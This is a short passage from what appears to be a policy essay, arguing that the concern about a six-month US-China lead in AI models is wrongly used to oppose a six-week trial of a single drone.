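The argument is also easy to apply to the wrong lead. The six-month lead that officials worry about is between the best American models and the best Chinese ones. A six-week trial of one drone delays that drone by six weeks but does not shorten the lead in models.
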